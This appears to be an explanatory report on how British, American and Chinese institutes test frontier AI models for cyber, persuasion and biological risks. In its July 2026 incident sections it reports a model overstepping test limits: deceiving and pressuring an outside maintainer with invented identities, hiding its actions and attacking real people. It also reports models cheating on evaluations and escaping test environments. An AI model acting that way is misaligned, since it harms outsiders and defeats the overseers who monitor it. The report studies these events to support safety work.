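AISI aims to reduce harm by briefing decision-makers in Britain, the United States and other friendly governments on its results, and by turning its findings into common standards. It also tells developers about dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards so that they can fix them. This depends on developers agreeing to work with AISI, although a proposed UK law on testing powers could change that.

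Some of this work is simple. For the criminal misuse test, AISI and other government bodies wrote a set of requests for technical help with crime, some plainly harmful and others with possible legitimate uses. They reworded the requests to make a larger set and put them to many models. Another model then graded each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. A high share of substantial answers means that the refusal training has gaps, and AISI can tell the developer where they are. The test doesn't measure whether the answers would help a criminal more than a web search would, but AISI plans uplift studies on crime to find out. Each request was also a single text message, whereas a real criminal could ask follow-up questions.

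AISI has already run one in biology, described in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. People without a scientific background wrote instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those using frontier models as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, this would mean a 54% success rate for the group using models. The effect is much larger than Hong and colleagues found when novices had to do the lab work themselves.

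For autonomous systems, AISI breaks a dangerous ability into the smaller skills it requires and tests each one. It built 50 tasks around self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers without help. Success rates on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. At the time, AISI had no evidence of models trying to replicate themselves spontaneously.

### From short tests to simulated networks

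AISI has published more on cyber misuse than on any other area. Many of its cyber tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find protected data on a computer system. AISI also has cyber and AI experts test models by hand, because automated tests can miss what a skilled attacker could get a model to do.

According to the Trends Report, in early 2024 models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks, which need less than a year's experience. By late 2025 they completed half. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete at least one expert-level task, which usually needs more than ten years' experience. The length of the cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling about every eight months, or faster.

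Short tasks leave out much of what makes an attack difficult, such as exploring a network, moving between machines and recovering from mistakes. A model with a 95% chance of getting each step right, and no second attempts, would complete a 32-step attack only about 19% of the time (0.95³² = 0.19). AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out an attack from beginning to end.

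One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network. It has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also succeeded at 73% of the expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

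A later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. It also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in three of ten. Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate well. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the later version may not have been twice as good. It matters more that a model could do it at all, since an attacker can try again.

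In July, AISI published a comparison of open-weight and closed models on its cyber tasks. The open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI also found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so a score can overstate a model's ability unless someone checks how the model achieved it.

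### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a much harder range called Zero Energy. It worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. The earlier ranges had a weak path for the models to find, but Zero Energy has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026). The network might therefore have been impossible to break into, and AISI expected it to last much longer than it did.

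Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for the three OpenAI models that AISI tested:

| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time (hours) | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools without help. AISI had not seen this in its ranges before. It said the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability.

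Twelve successes in twelve runs are much stronger evidence than three in ten. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve only about one time in 20. But all the runs were against one network, so they provide little evidence about how many other networks the model could break into.

The test conditions also helped the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. A real company's defenders would have had most of a day to notice a typical attack by GPT-6.2 Astra. Some would have noticed, but many small organisations have nobody watching at night. AISI would learn a lot by repeating the test with defenders present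 and the error fixed.

Even with these reservations, the attack is strikingly cheap. RAND's weakest class of attacker, a hobbyist with up to $1,000, could pay for several. The hobbyist lacks a version of the model without safeguards, but open-weight models may eventually provide an equivalent. If they stay four to seven months behind, one as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra will appear between March and June 2027. This estimate is rough because AISI measured the gap on other cyber tasks and the gap could widen or narrow. Companies should still treat it as a reason to improve their security now. The NCSC responded to Zero Energy with similar urgency, warning in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier AI changes the risks for every organisation.

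### Experiments on political persuasion

AISI can test a model's hacking ability without involving people, but it needs human volunteers to test whether a model can change someone's mind. In December 2025, the journal *Science* published AISI's largest study of persuasion by AI, led by Kobi Hackenburg. It covered 76,977 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues.

Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100. Most then talked with a model that the researchers had told to argue for a position, and rated the statement again. The researchers compared them with control groups that did not have this conversation to measure how far the model had moved people's opinions. They also checked 466,769 factual claims that the models made.

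GPT-4o moved people's opinions 41% further in conversation than with a short written message, and GPT-4.5 moved them 52% further. About 36% to 42% of the conversations' effect remained a month later.

The researchers varied the models' size, training and instructions to see what made them persuasive. Tailoring arguments to someone's age, politics or other characteristics, which many people fear, added less than one percentage point on average. Extra training for persuasion mattered much more, raising persuasiveness by up to 51%, and the choice of instructions raised it by up to 27%. The most effective instruction was to give people a lot of facts and evidence.

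The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers combined the most effective methods, the model moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. About 30% of its factual claims were inaccurate. The study doesn't show that false claims persuade people better than true ones, since a model that has to make many claims may run out of accurate ones.

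These findings suggest that it would be hard to keep persuasive AI away from propagandists. With extra training, a small open-weight model became about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, so the few companies that make the largest models could not control access to persuasive AI on their own. Restricting personal data would also do little to reduce the effects that the researchers measured.

The experiment tested how persuasive a model can be once someone is listening, and it probably overstates what such a model could do in an election. The researchers paid people to take part, while a campaign would first have to persuade voters to spend several minutes arguing about politics with a chatbot. People also hear opposing arguments from friends, newspapers and other chatbots.

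### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, models that AISI was testing attacked people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI's *Incident Report* says the test compared seven models on two cyber ranges over 122 runs. AISI had given the models internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Both were common practice when testing the limits of what a model can do.

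On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems. Within about an hour, staff had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. They then searched the records and found 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in ten of the runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs with such actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
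| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The overwhelming majority of the 122 runs went as intended, as AISI stresses, but Mythos 5 went outside the limits in about one in five of its runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left public messages that helped other agents working on the same challenge. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But AISI admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were careful, and no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

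According to AISI, nobody told the agent to deceive anyone. It had a difficult goal, kept looking for ways to reach it, and found some that involved deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made this worse by leading the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the task. However, the agent behaved similarly in some runs where it had everything it needed. AISI had not told it to leave outsiders alone because AISI thought a model with alignment training would not need that instruction. AISI had also failed to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable.

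AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, so this was not an escape. But it did involve deception and disregard for limits, two behaviours that worry researchers who study loss of control, and it happened outside an artificial scenario. The agent was only trying to finish its task, so there is no sign that it was pursuing power for its own sake.

### Whether the model thought the people were real

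In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated person. If it believed this, the incident would be mostly a misunderstanding, and clearer information would prevent another incident. In a study for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this explanation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

On long tasks, a model works partly from a summary of what it has done so far. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then let the model continue in a simulator with no internet access. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person.

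After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and outside the task. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every observed run, so missing information cannot be the main explanation. The researchers then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, and it still did so in three of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues call the behaviour "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 types of invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Random mistakes would sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion. For example, Mythos 5 took a file written for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers suspect that training had rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they could not check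 this without more information about Anthropic's training.

They also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to see whether the problem was limited to Mythos 5. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

| Model | Share of runs (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 |
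| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 |

The two models scored zero for different reasons. Claude Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would run into practical obstacles, so the model might behave worse if attacking were easier.

GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, and it might act differently on the real internet. Its attacks still broke the rules of the challenge. AISI recommends that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model suspects a simulation, since Mythos 5 attacked a real person while calling them simulated.

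Anthropic published its own assessment in October and judged that Mythos 5 had shown severe overreach and dishonesty, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the model acted outside the test in nine of its 43 runs, and notes that the public versions of Anthropic's models have safeguards that AISI had switched off. Anthropic also found, in a similar internal incident, that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards treating its targets as simulated.

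The two organisations disagree about why newer Claude models behave better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives the competing explanations as better training and greater awareness of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot separate the two. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while newer Claude models did so much more often. The improvement may be real, but these tests can't establish that. Apollo Research and OpenAI had the same problem when they tried to determine how much their training against scheming had achieved.

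Motivated reasoning is a particular problem for anyone who monitors AI agents by reading their written reasoning. Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged the model in the company's incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. A monitor therefore has to check the facts the reasoning relies on, such as whether a target is part of the exercise.

### Security changes since July

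AISI staff must now justify internet access for each test. The institute is adding finer controls on what models can reach and monitoring that can block an action during a test. Before July, general security monitoring had picked up the problem only after the agent acted. AISI also checks that each task can be completed by the intended route, and is searching its past evaluations for similar behaviour it missed. METR is reviewing the incident independently.

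AISI (2026) says a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. This is the right principle, but following it can mean testing a model without internet access. A real attacker can use the internet, so the model may look less dangerous than it is. Including a copy of the useful parts of the internet in the test would partly solve this, though the most capable models may recognise the copy.

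The Zero Energy test in November also had a set-up error, which gave the models extra access within a simulation. It harmed nobody, but it shows how hard these systems are to configure correctly, even for specialists who had recently promised more checks. To its credit, AISI disclosed the July incident within a week, including its own mistakes, as CSET and others want AI companies to do.

### Advice to developers

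AISI tests safeguards by trying to get past them. In its Trends Report, it said it had found weaknesses in every system it had tested, but that the best safeguards were improving quickly. For some kinds of malicious request, its experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as they had needed for another model released six months earlier. Developers can use such findings to fix weaknesses before criminals discover them. But criminals can choose whichever model is easiest to misuse, so better safeguards on one model do not protect people from the misuse of another.

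AISI also tests remedies that other institutes have proposed. In October 2026, it reported on filtering the training data of open-weight models that work with proteins. Filtering removed dangerous abilities with little damage to useful ones, but the effect might not last if someone trained the model further. The result supports SecureBio's recommendation to filter training data, but only as a partial safeguard. The same month, AISI published its views on the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently need.

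After the July incident, AISI also advised organisations in general to get basic cyber security right and to be careful when checking code from outsiders. Such care had worked in that incident, when a maintainer stopped Mythos 5.

Since April 2024, AISI has also let other testers use Inspect, its free software framework for running evaluations. Smaller institutes therefore don't have to build their own, and results are easier to compare.

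### The Alignment Project

Most of AISI's testing can find problems with a model's aims but can't fix them. The Alignment Project pays outside researchers to look for solutions. Its first grants, announced in February 2026, went to 60 projects, and new partners brought its total funding to £27 million.

The partners include AI companies such as Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, which have an interest in the results because they need models that do what people intend. This is less of a conflict of interest than paying for tests of their own products would be, but it could still steer money towards methods that suit the way companies already build models.

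AISI also ran an earlier programme on how society can cope with widespread AI, which awarded 20 grants of up to £200,000 each in April 2025. Both programmes are too recent to judge by whether models have become safer.

### The international network

In April 2024, Britain agreed to test models jointly with the United States, and later that year the two countries' institutes examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. They have since worked together on other models, including China's Kimi K3. AISI also has agreements with institutes in countries such as Canada and Australia.

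A wider network of government institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with nine countries and the European Union as founding members. It has also dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The members ran tests together in a joint exercise published in July 2025. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. Singapore's part covered nine languages, which matters because a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language. The members were more interested in how to test agents than in ranking models. They also examined how well one model can judge another's behaviour, since testers increasingly use AI to read records that are too long for people.

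Shared methods could save a developer from repeating the same test for every government, and would make it harder to dismiss a worrying result as the product of one country's method. The network met again in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on shared practices. It cannot make a company act on a result, and China, which produces many of the best open-weight models, was not among its founding members.

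## The US testing centre and national security risks

The US counterpart to AISI began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). After an executive order of 29 September 2026, it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Like AISI, it concentrates on risks to national security, but it gives much more attention to which country a model comes from.

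### What changed with each name

The institute's priorities changed in 2025 along with its name. In March, it had already sent its outside research partners a new agreement that dropped the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" and asked them to reduce "ideological bias". In June, the Commerce Department told the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. According to NIST, the White House's later AI Action Plan directs the centre to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models and to assess how widely people adopt foreign AI, the state of international competition, and whether rivals' models introduce security flaws or foreign influence.

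The centre continues much of the technical work it did under its first name, including testing models with Britain before their release, drafting guidelines on preventing misuse and studying how attackers hijack AI agents. It has also agreed to help evaluate AI systems that federal agencies may buy, according to NIST's list of projects.

The 2026 change was mostly in vocabulary. The September order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in federal use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and the centre's documents now write "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI". An "SI agent" in these documents is an ordinary AI agent and need not be superintelligent in Hendrycks and colleagues' sense. NIST has also applied the new term to a workshop it held in May, four months before the order. The centre took up a new subject that autumn, agents that break out of tests, but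 it did so because of a series of break-ins over the summer, not because of the order.

### Which risks count as demonstrable

Lutnick defended the 2025 changes by saying that officials had long used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. There is also a practical case for a narrow remit, because a small centre can measure whether a model breaks into a network. People of different politics will mostly accept that result, but they are less likely to agree on whether a model is fair.

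Critics object that the remit leaves out some harms. A researcher at one of the partner organisations told *Wired* in 2025 that the new agreement could allow discriminatory algorithms to go unchecked. The Ada Lovelace Institute raised a similar objection when Britain dropped bias from AISI's remit. A list of cyber, biological and chemical risks would also exclude most of the recent entries in the AI Incident Database, such as scams, faked videos and wrongful arrests.

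The word "demonstrable" is also a problem, because a risk becomes demonstrable only when someone has built a good test for it or it has already done harm. The 2025 examples did not include loss of control, but a year later, after agents had attacked real companies, the centre was writing guidance on it. A testing centre is most useful when it looks for dangers before they become demonstrable, so a strict reading of its remit would waste much of its value.

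### The May 2026 testing agreements

On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed agreements with the original institute in 2024. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the new agreements as earlier partnerships renegotiated to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan.

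Developers often give the centre a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that refusals do not stop testers from measuring what it can do. Specialists from across the government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings. This is an advantage over private testers, because officials who know how a particular weapon works can check whether a model can provide the same information, without putting the answers in a public benchmark.

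By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Its director, Chris Fall, called independent measurement essential to understanding what frontier AI means for national security. But the agreements aim at "voluntary product improvements", so each developer decides what to do about a bad result.

Outsiders also see little of this work. The model evaluations posted on NIST's news page in 2025 and 2026 are all of Chinese models, although the reports include American models for comparison. It makes sense to keep the details of a dangerous capability secret, but it is harder to justify not saying whether an American developer fixed a problem that the government found.

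### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month gap

In April 2026 the centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, and concluded that it was about eight months behind the best American models (CAISI, 2026).

To compare models across many benchmarks, the centre borrows a method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student and each task as a question, then estimates the ability of every model (θ) and the difficulty of every task (δ) from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The chance that a model solves a task is:

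p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of succeeding. The centre then converts ability to a scale on which an extra 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. The table gives some of the benchmark scores, in per cent, and the overall result on that scale.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32 | 46 | 71 |
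| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| School mathematics competition (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| Overall ability (points) | 800 | 999 | 1,260 |

GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which means its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

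By DeepSeek's own figures, its model was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. The centre put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. The disagreement comes mainly from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond and the mathematics tests, all three models in the table score at least 90%, so these tests barely separate them. The centre's estimate is more convincing than DeepSeek's because it committed to its benchmarks in advance and included two whose questions were unlikely to have been in anyone's training data.

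The eight-month figure is still rough. It gives five subject areas equal weight, but the cyber area has only one benchmark, and the centre estimated DeepSeek's score on it from part of the tasks. Outsiders also cannot check PortBench because the centre keeps it private.

The gap in cyber ability, the area that matters most for security, looks smaller for a more recent model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers another Chinese open-weight model, released in June. It matched an American model about six months older in overall ability, and Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, in cyber ability. The cyber gap is consistent with the four to seven months that UK AISI measured on its own cyber tasks.

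The centre also compared prices and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. Low prices help explain why people adopt Chinese models, though they don't measure how dangerous the models are. The centre's tasks under the AI Action Plan include studying this adoption.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The American and British institutes published a joint assessment on 23 July.

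They used two tests. The first, ExploitBench, contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model receives a flawed version of V8 and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Its score depends on how many milestones it reaches, from crashing the program to being able to run any code on the target's machine. The second, The Last Ones, is AISI's simulated company network.

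The table combines results from UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) with the American average on ExploitBench from Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score (%) | 24 | 32 | 76 |
| Flaws that led to full control, out of 41 | – | 0 | 20 |
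| Steps completed in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 was "significantly below" the leading models, and the averages support this. But Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, and an attacker with a copy can keep trying. One success is too few to establish the success rate, and the simulated network had no defenders. Even so, no model had completed the attack before April, and by July a free model sometimes could.

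The comparison also makes Kimi K3 look less useful to criminals than it is. The institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards, such as filters that block requests, to measure the models' full ability. The public cannot switch these off. Kimi K3's own safeguards were on but did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

CAISI tested safeguards more thoroughly for GLM-5.2. The model refused most of 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, even when testers added the best of 30 publicly known tricks for getting past refusals. But it never refused to build an attack in ten ExploitBench tasks, which do not state a malicious purpose, so a criminal could get help by leaving the purpose out.

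GLM-5.2 did better when testers hid hostile instructions in the emails, calendar entries and documents it was working with. None of 31 publicly available attacks of this kind succeeded. A program that searched for new attacks needed more attempts to succeed than it did with other open-weight models, though fewer than with American closed models. The centre has an obvious political interest in finding faults in Chinese models, so publishing results like these counts in its favour.

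### What counts as a control incident

In October 2026 the centre began addressing how agents behave during training and testing. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all said their models had escaped from test environments over the summer and hacked real organisations. The centre responded with ten voluntary practices written with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

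NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident by three conditions:

- An agent takes significant actions.
- Neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take them.
- The actions break a rule, control or security measure that the operator set to limit the task or to keep people in charge.

The rule can be implicit, which matters for cases like the July 2026 incident at AISI, where the testers had not told the agent to leave outsiders alone. The actions don't have to harm anyone or involve hacking, so an agent that makes a payment without permission could qualify. The agencies do not treat it as a control incident if a stranger tricks an agent with instructions hidden in a web page, because the agent was following instructions. A near-miss is an event that stops short of an incident but carries a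 foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

A weakness of the definition is that it measures an agent against its operator's own limits, so a careless company that sets few limits will have fewer incidents to report than a strict one. Including implicit rules helps only if the company is honest about what it would have forbidden.

### The ten practices in an invented case

Suppose a company leaves an agent working over a weekend on a program that compresses files. The agent is supposed to use one machine, but it finds a password for a supplier's server in an old settings file, logs in and runs extra experiments there. On Monday the program is better than anyone expected, and nothing is broken. This is still a control incident, because nobody told the agent to use the supplier's server and the company plainly would not have allowed it. If an engineer had found the password before the agent used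 it, this would have been a near-miss.

The agencies group the ten practices into five stages. The last column shows how the company might apply them.

| Stage | Practice | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Use a fresh machine with no old files, and block every connection that the task does not need |
| Prepare | 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Rehearse a weekend incident, and give the supplier a way to report strange logins |
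| Detect | 3. Monitoring | Raise an alarm when the agent contacts an unfamiliar server |
| Detect | 4. Checking and securing the monitors | Trigger the alarm on purpose beforehand, and keep the agent away from its settings |
| Respond | 5. Evidence | Save the agent's records before anyone restarts the machine |
| Respond | 6. Shutdown | Stop the agent and anything it left running at the supplier |
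| Recover | 7. Containment | Cancel the password and look for others before the agent resumes work |
| Report | 8. Affected parties | Tell the supplier what the agent did on its server |
| Report | 9. Government | Notify the authorities |
| Report | 10. The public | Publish an account that other developers can learn from |

The first practice would probably have helped most here. With no password to find and no route to the supplier, it would not have mattered whether the agent respected its limits. The agencies advise companies to assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in a system's setup, and the events of summer 2026 support that advice.

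Monitoring is harder to get right. The guidance warns against relying only on AI systems to watch other AI systems. But METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies do almost exactly this, because their agents produce far more records than people can read. Experts who spoke to Johnson's publication favoured combining technical barriers, AI monitors and human oversight. In the invented case, an AI system could sort through the weekend's records, a simple rule could block the connection, and a person could decide how to respond to the alarm.

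The guidance also asks senior executives to hear about the risks and then take part in decisions to pause or restart work, and it asks companies to bring in independent auditors. Johnson reports that critics think Anthropic and OpenAI depend too much on a few small research groups, such as METR and Redwood Research, and should use established security firms. Those firms know more about investigating break-ins, while METR knows more about why a model might deceive its monitors, so a serious incident would probably need both.

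Because the practices are voluntary, companies are most likely to fall short at the reporting stage. The agencies have also put off creating a common severity score, so for now one company might treat the supplier's case as a serious breach and notify the government, while another records it as a minor error.

### Incidents outside the developer

Most organisations that use agents did not build them, so it is less clear who should respond when something goes wrong. If a bank had rented the agent in the invented case, the bank would know about the supplier, but the developer might hold the records needed to explain the agent's behaviour.

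NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a report on this wider problem, based on a meeting of more than 400 people in May. It covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse and malfunction. Planned work includes clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users, improving ways to collect evidence and share information, and updating NIST's general guidelines on responding to cyber incidents. Clarifying responsibilities seems the most urgent, since neither the bank nor the developer could handle the incident well alone.

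### The draft guidance on measuring uplift

On 24 November 2026 the centre published draft guidance on uplift studies, and will take comments until 22 February 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The results of such studies depend heavily on the task, as the contrast between AISI's writing exercise and Active Site's laboratory trial shows.

The number of participants matters as much as the task. Suppose 5% of people succeed at something dangerous without AI, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 10% with AI. By a standard calculation, they would need about 430 people in each group, whereas Active Site's trial had 153 in total. If the centre is to concentrate on demonstrable risks, it will need studies large enough to detect them.

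## Shanghai AI Laboratory, Concordia AI and risk research in China

Chinese organisations study many of the models that the US centre tests, often with the same benchmarks. Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed research institute that also builds its own models. Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, tests models, advises developers and governments, and explains Chinese AI policy to foreign readers. In October 2026, Concordia AI sent a delegation to San Francisco to brief OpenAI's staff, as Maxwell (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI*.

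The laboratory has close ties to the government. Its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs an official group whose vice-chairs include an official from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. At the group's first meeting, Zhou proposed exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's test results.

China has no single counterpart to Britain's AISI. Instead, several institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association in 2025, partly to represent them abroad. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance's own set of tests. Concordia counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. However, EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) notes that nobody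 knows how much money reaches independent researchers.

### Yellow lines and red lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 and version 2.0 a year later. It is a set of procedures for developers, from identifying risks to deciding who in a company is accountable for them. AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the project's website, gives four kinds of risk, each with its own source:

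- **Misuse:** malicious people outside the company.
- **Loss of control:** a model's tendency to undermine control.
- **Accidents:** human error or a model's misjudgement.
- **Systemic risks:** a mismatch between the technology and society's institutions.

A red line is an outcome the framework treats as unacceptable, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model is getting close to one. Version 2.0 has red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical harm, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control.

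The idea comes from *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which called for safety to improve as fast as capability, so that plotting one against the other would give a 45-degree line. Models below the yellow line would need only basic testing, and those above it would need stricter safety measures.

Developers use the lines to sort models into three zones. They can release a model in the green zone with standard precautions, but one in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and authorisation. They restrict the development or deployment of models in the red zone.

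Assessors place a model by considering its deployment environment (where and under what oversight people use it), the threat source (who or what could set off the harm) and its enabling capability (what it can do without extra safeguards). *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds a fourth factor, societal resilience, which is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. Concordia wrote this companion document with Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models. A model crosses a threshold when the first three factors together outpace the fourth. There is no formula for this, so two careful assessors could reach different answers.

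### Working through a biological risk

One red line in the first version was "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that the framework tests for this with the biology questions in WMDP and another benchmark, LAB-Bench.

Suppose a new model can work out why someone's virus culture failed. The assessment depends heavily on how the company plans to release it:

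| Factor | On the company's servers | As an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The company can monitor requests and close accounts | Anyone can run it, and the company cannot see them |
| Threat source | Mainly people who get past the safeguards | Also people who retrain the model and share the result |
| Capability | What the model does with its safeguards on | The most that a skilled team could get out of it |
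| Resilience | DNA screening and outbreak detection | The same, though defenders can also adapt the model |

The same model could be rated yellow if it runs on a server but red if people can download it, so Tse and colleagues want lower capability thresholds for open-weight models. They point out that an ordinary user doesn't need to know how to remove safeguards, because one professional team can do it and publish the altered model for everyone.

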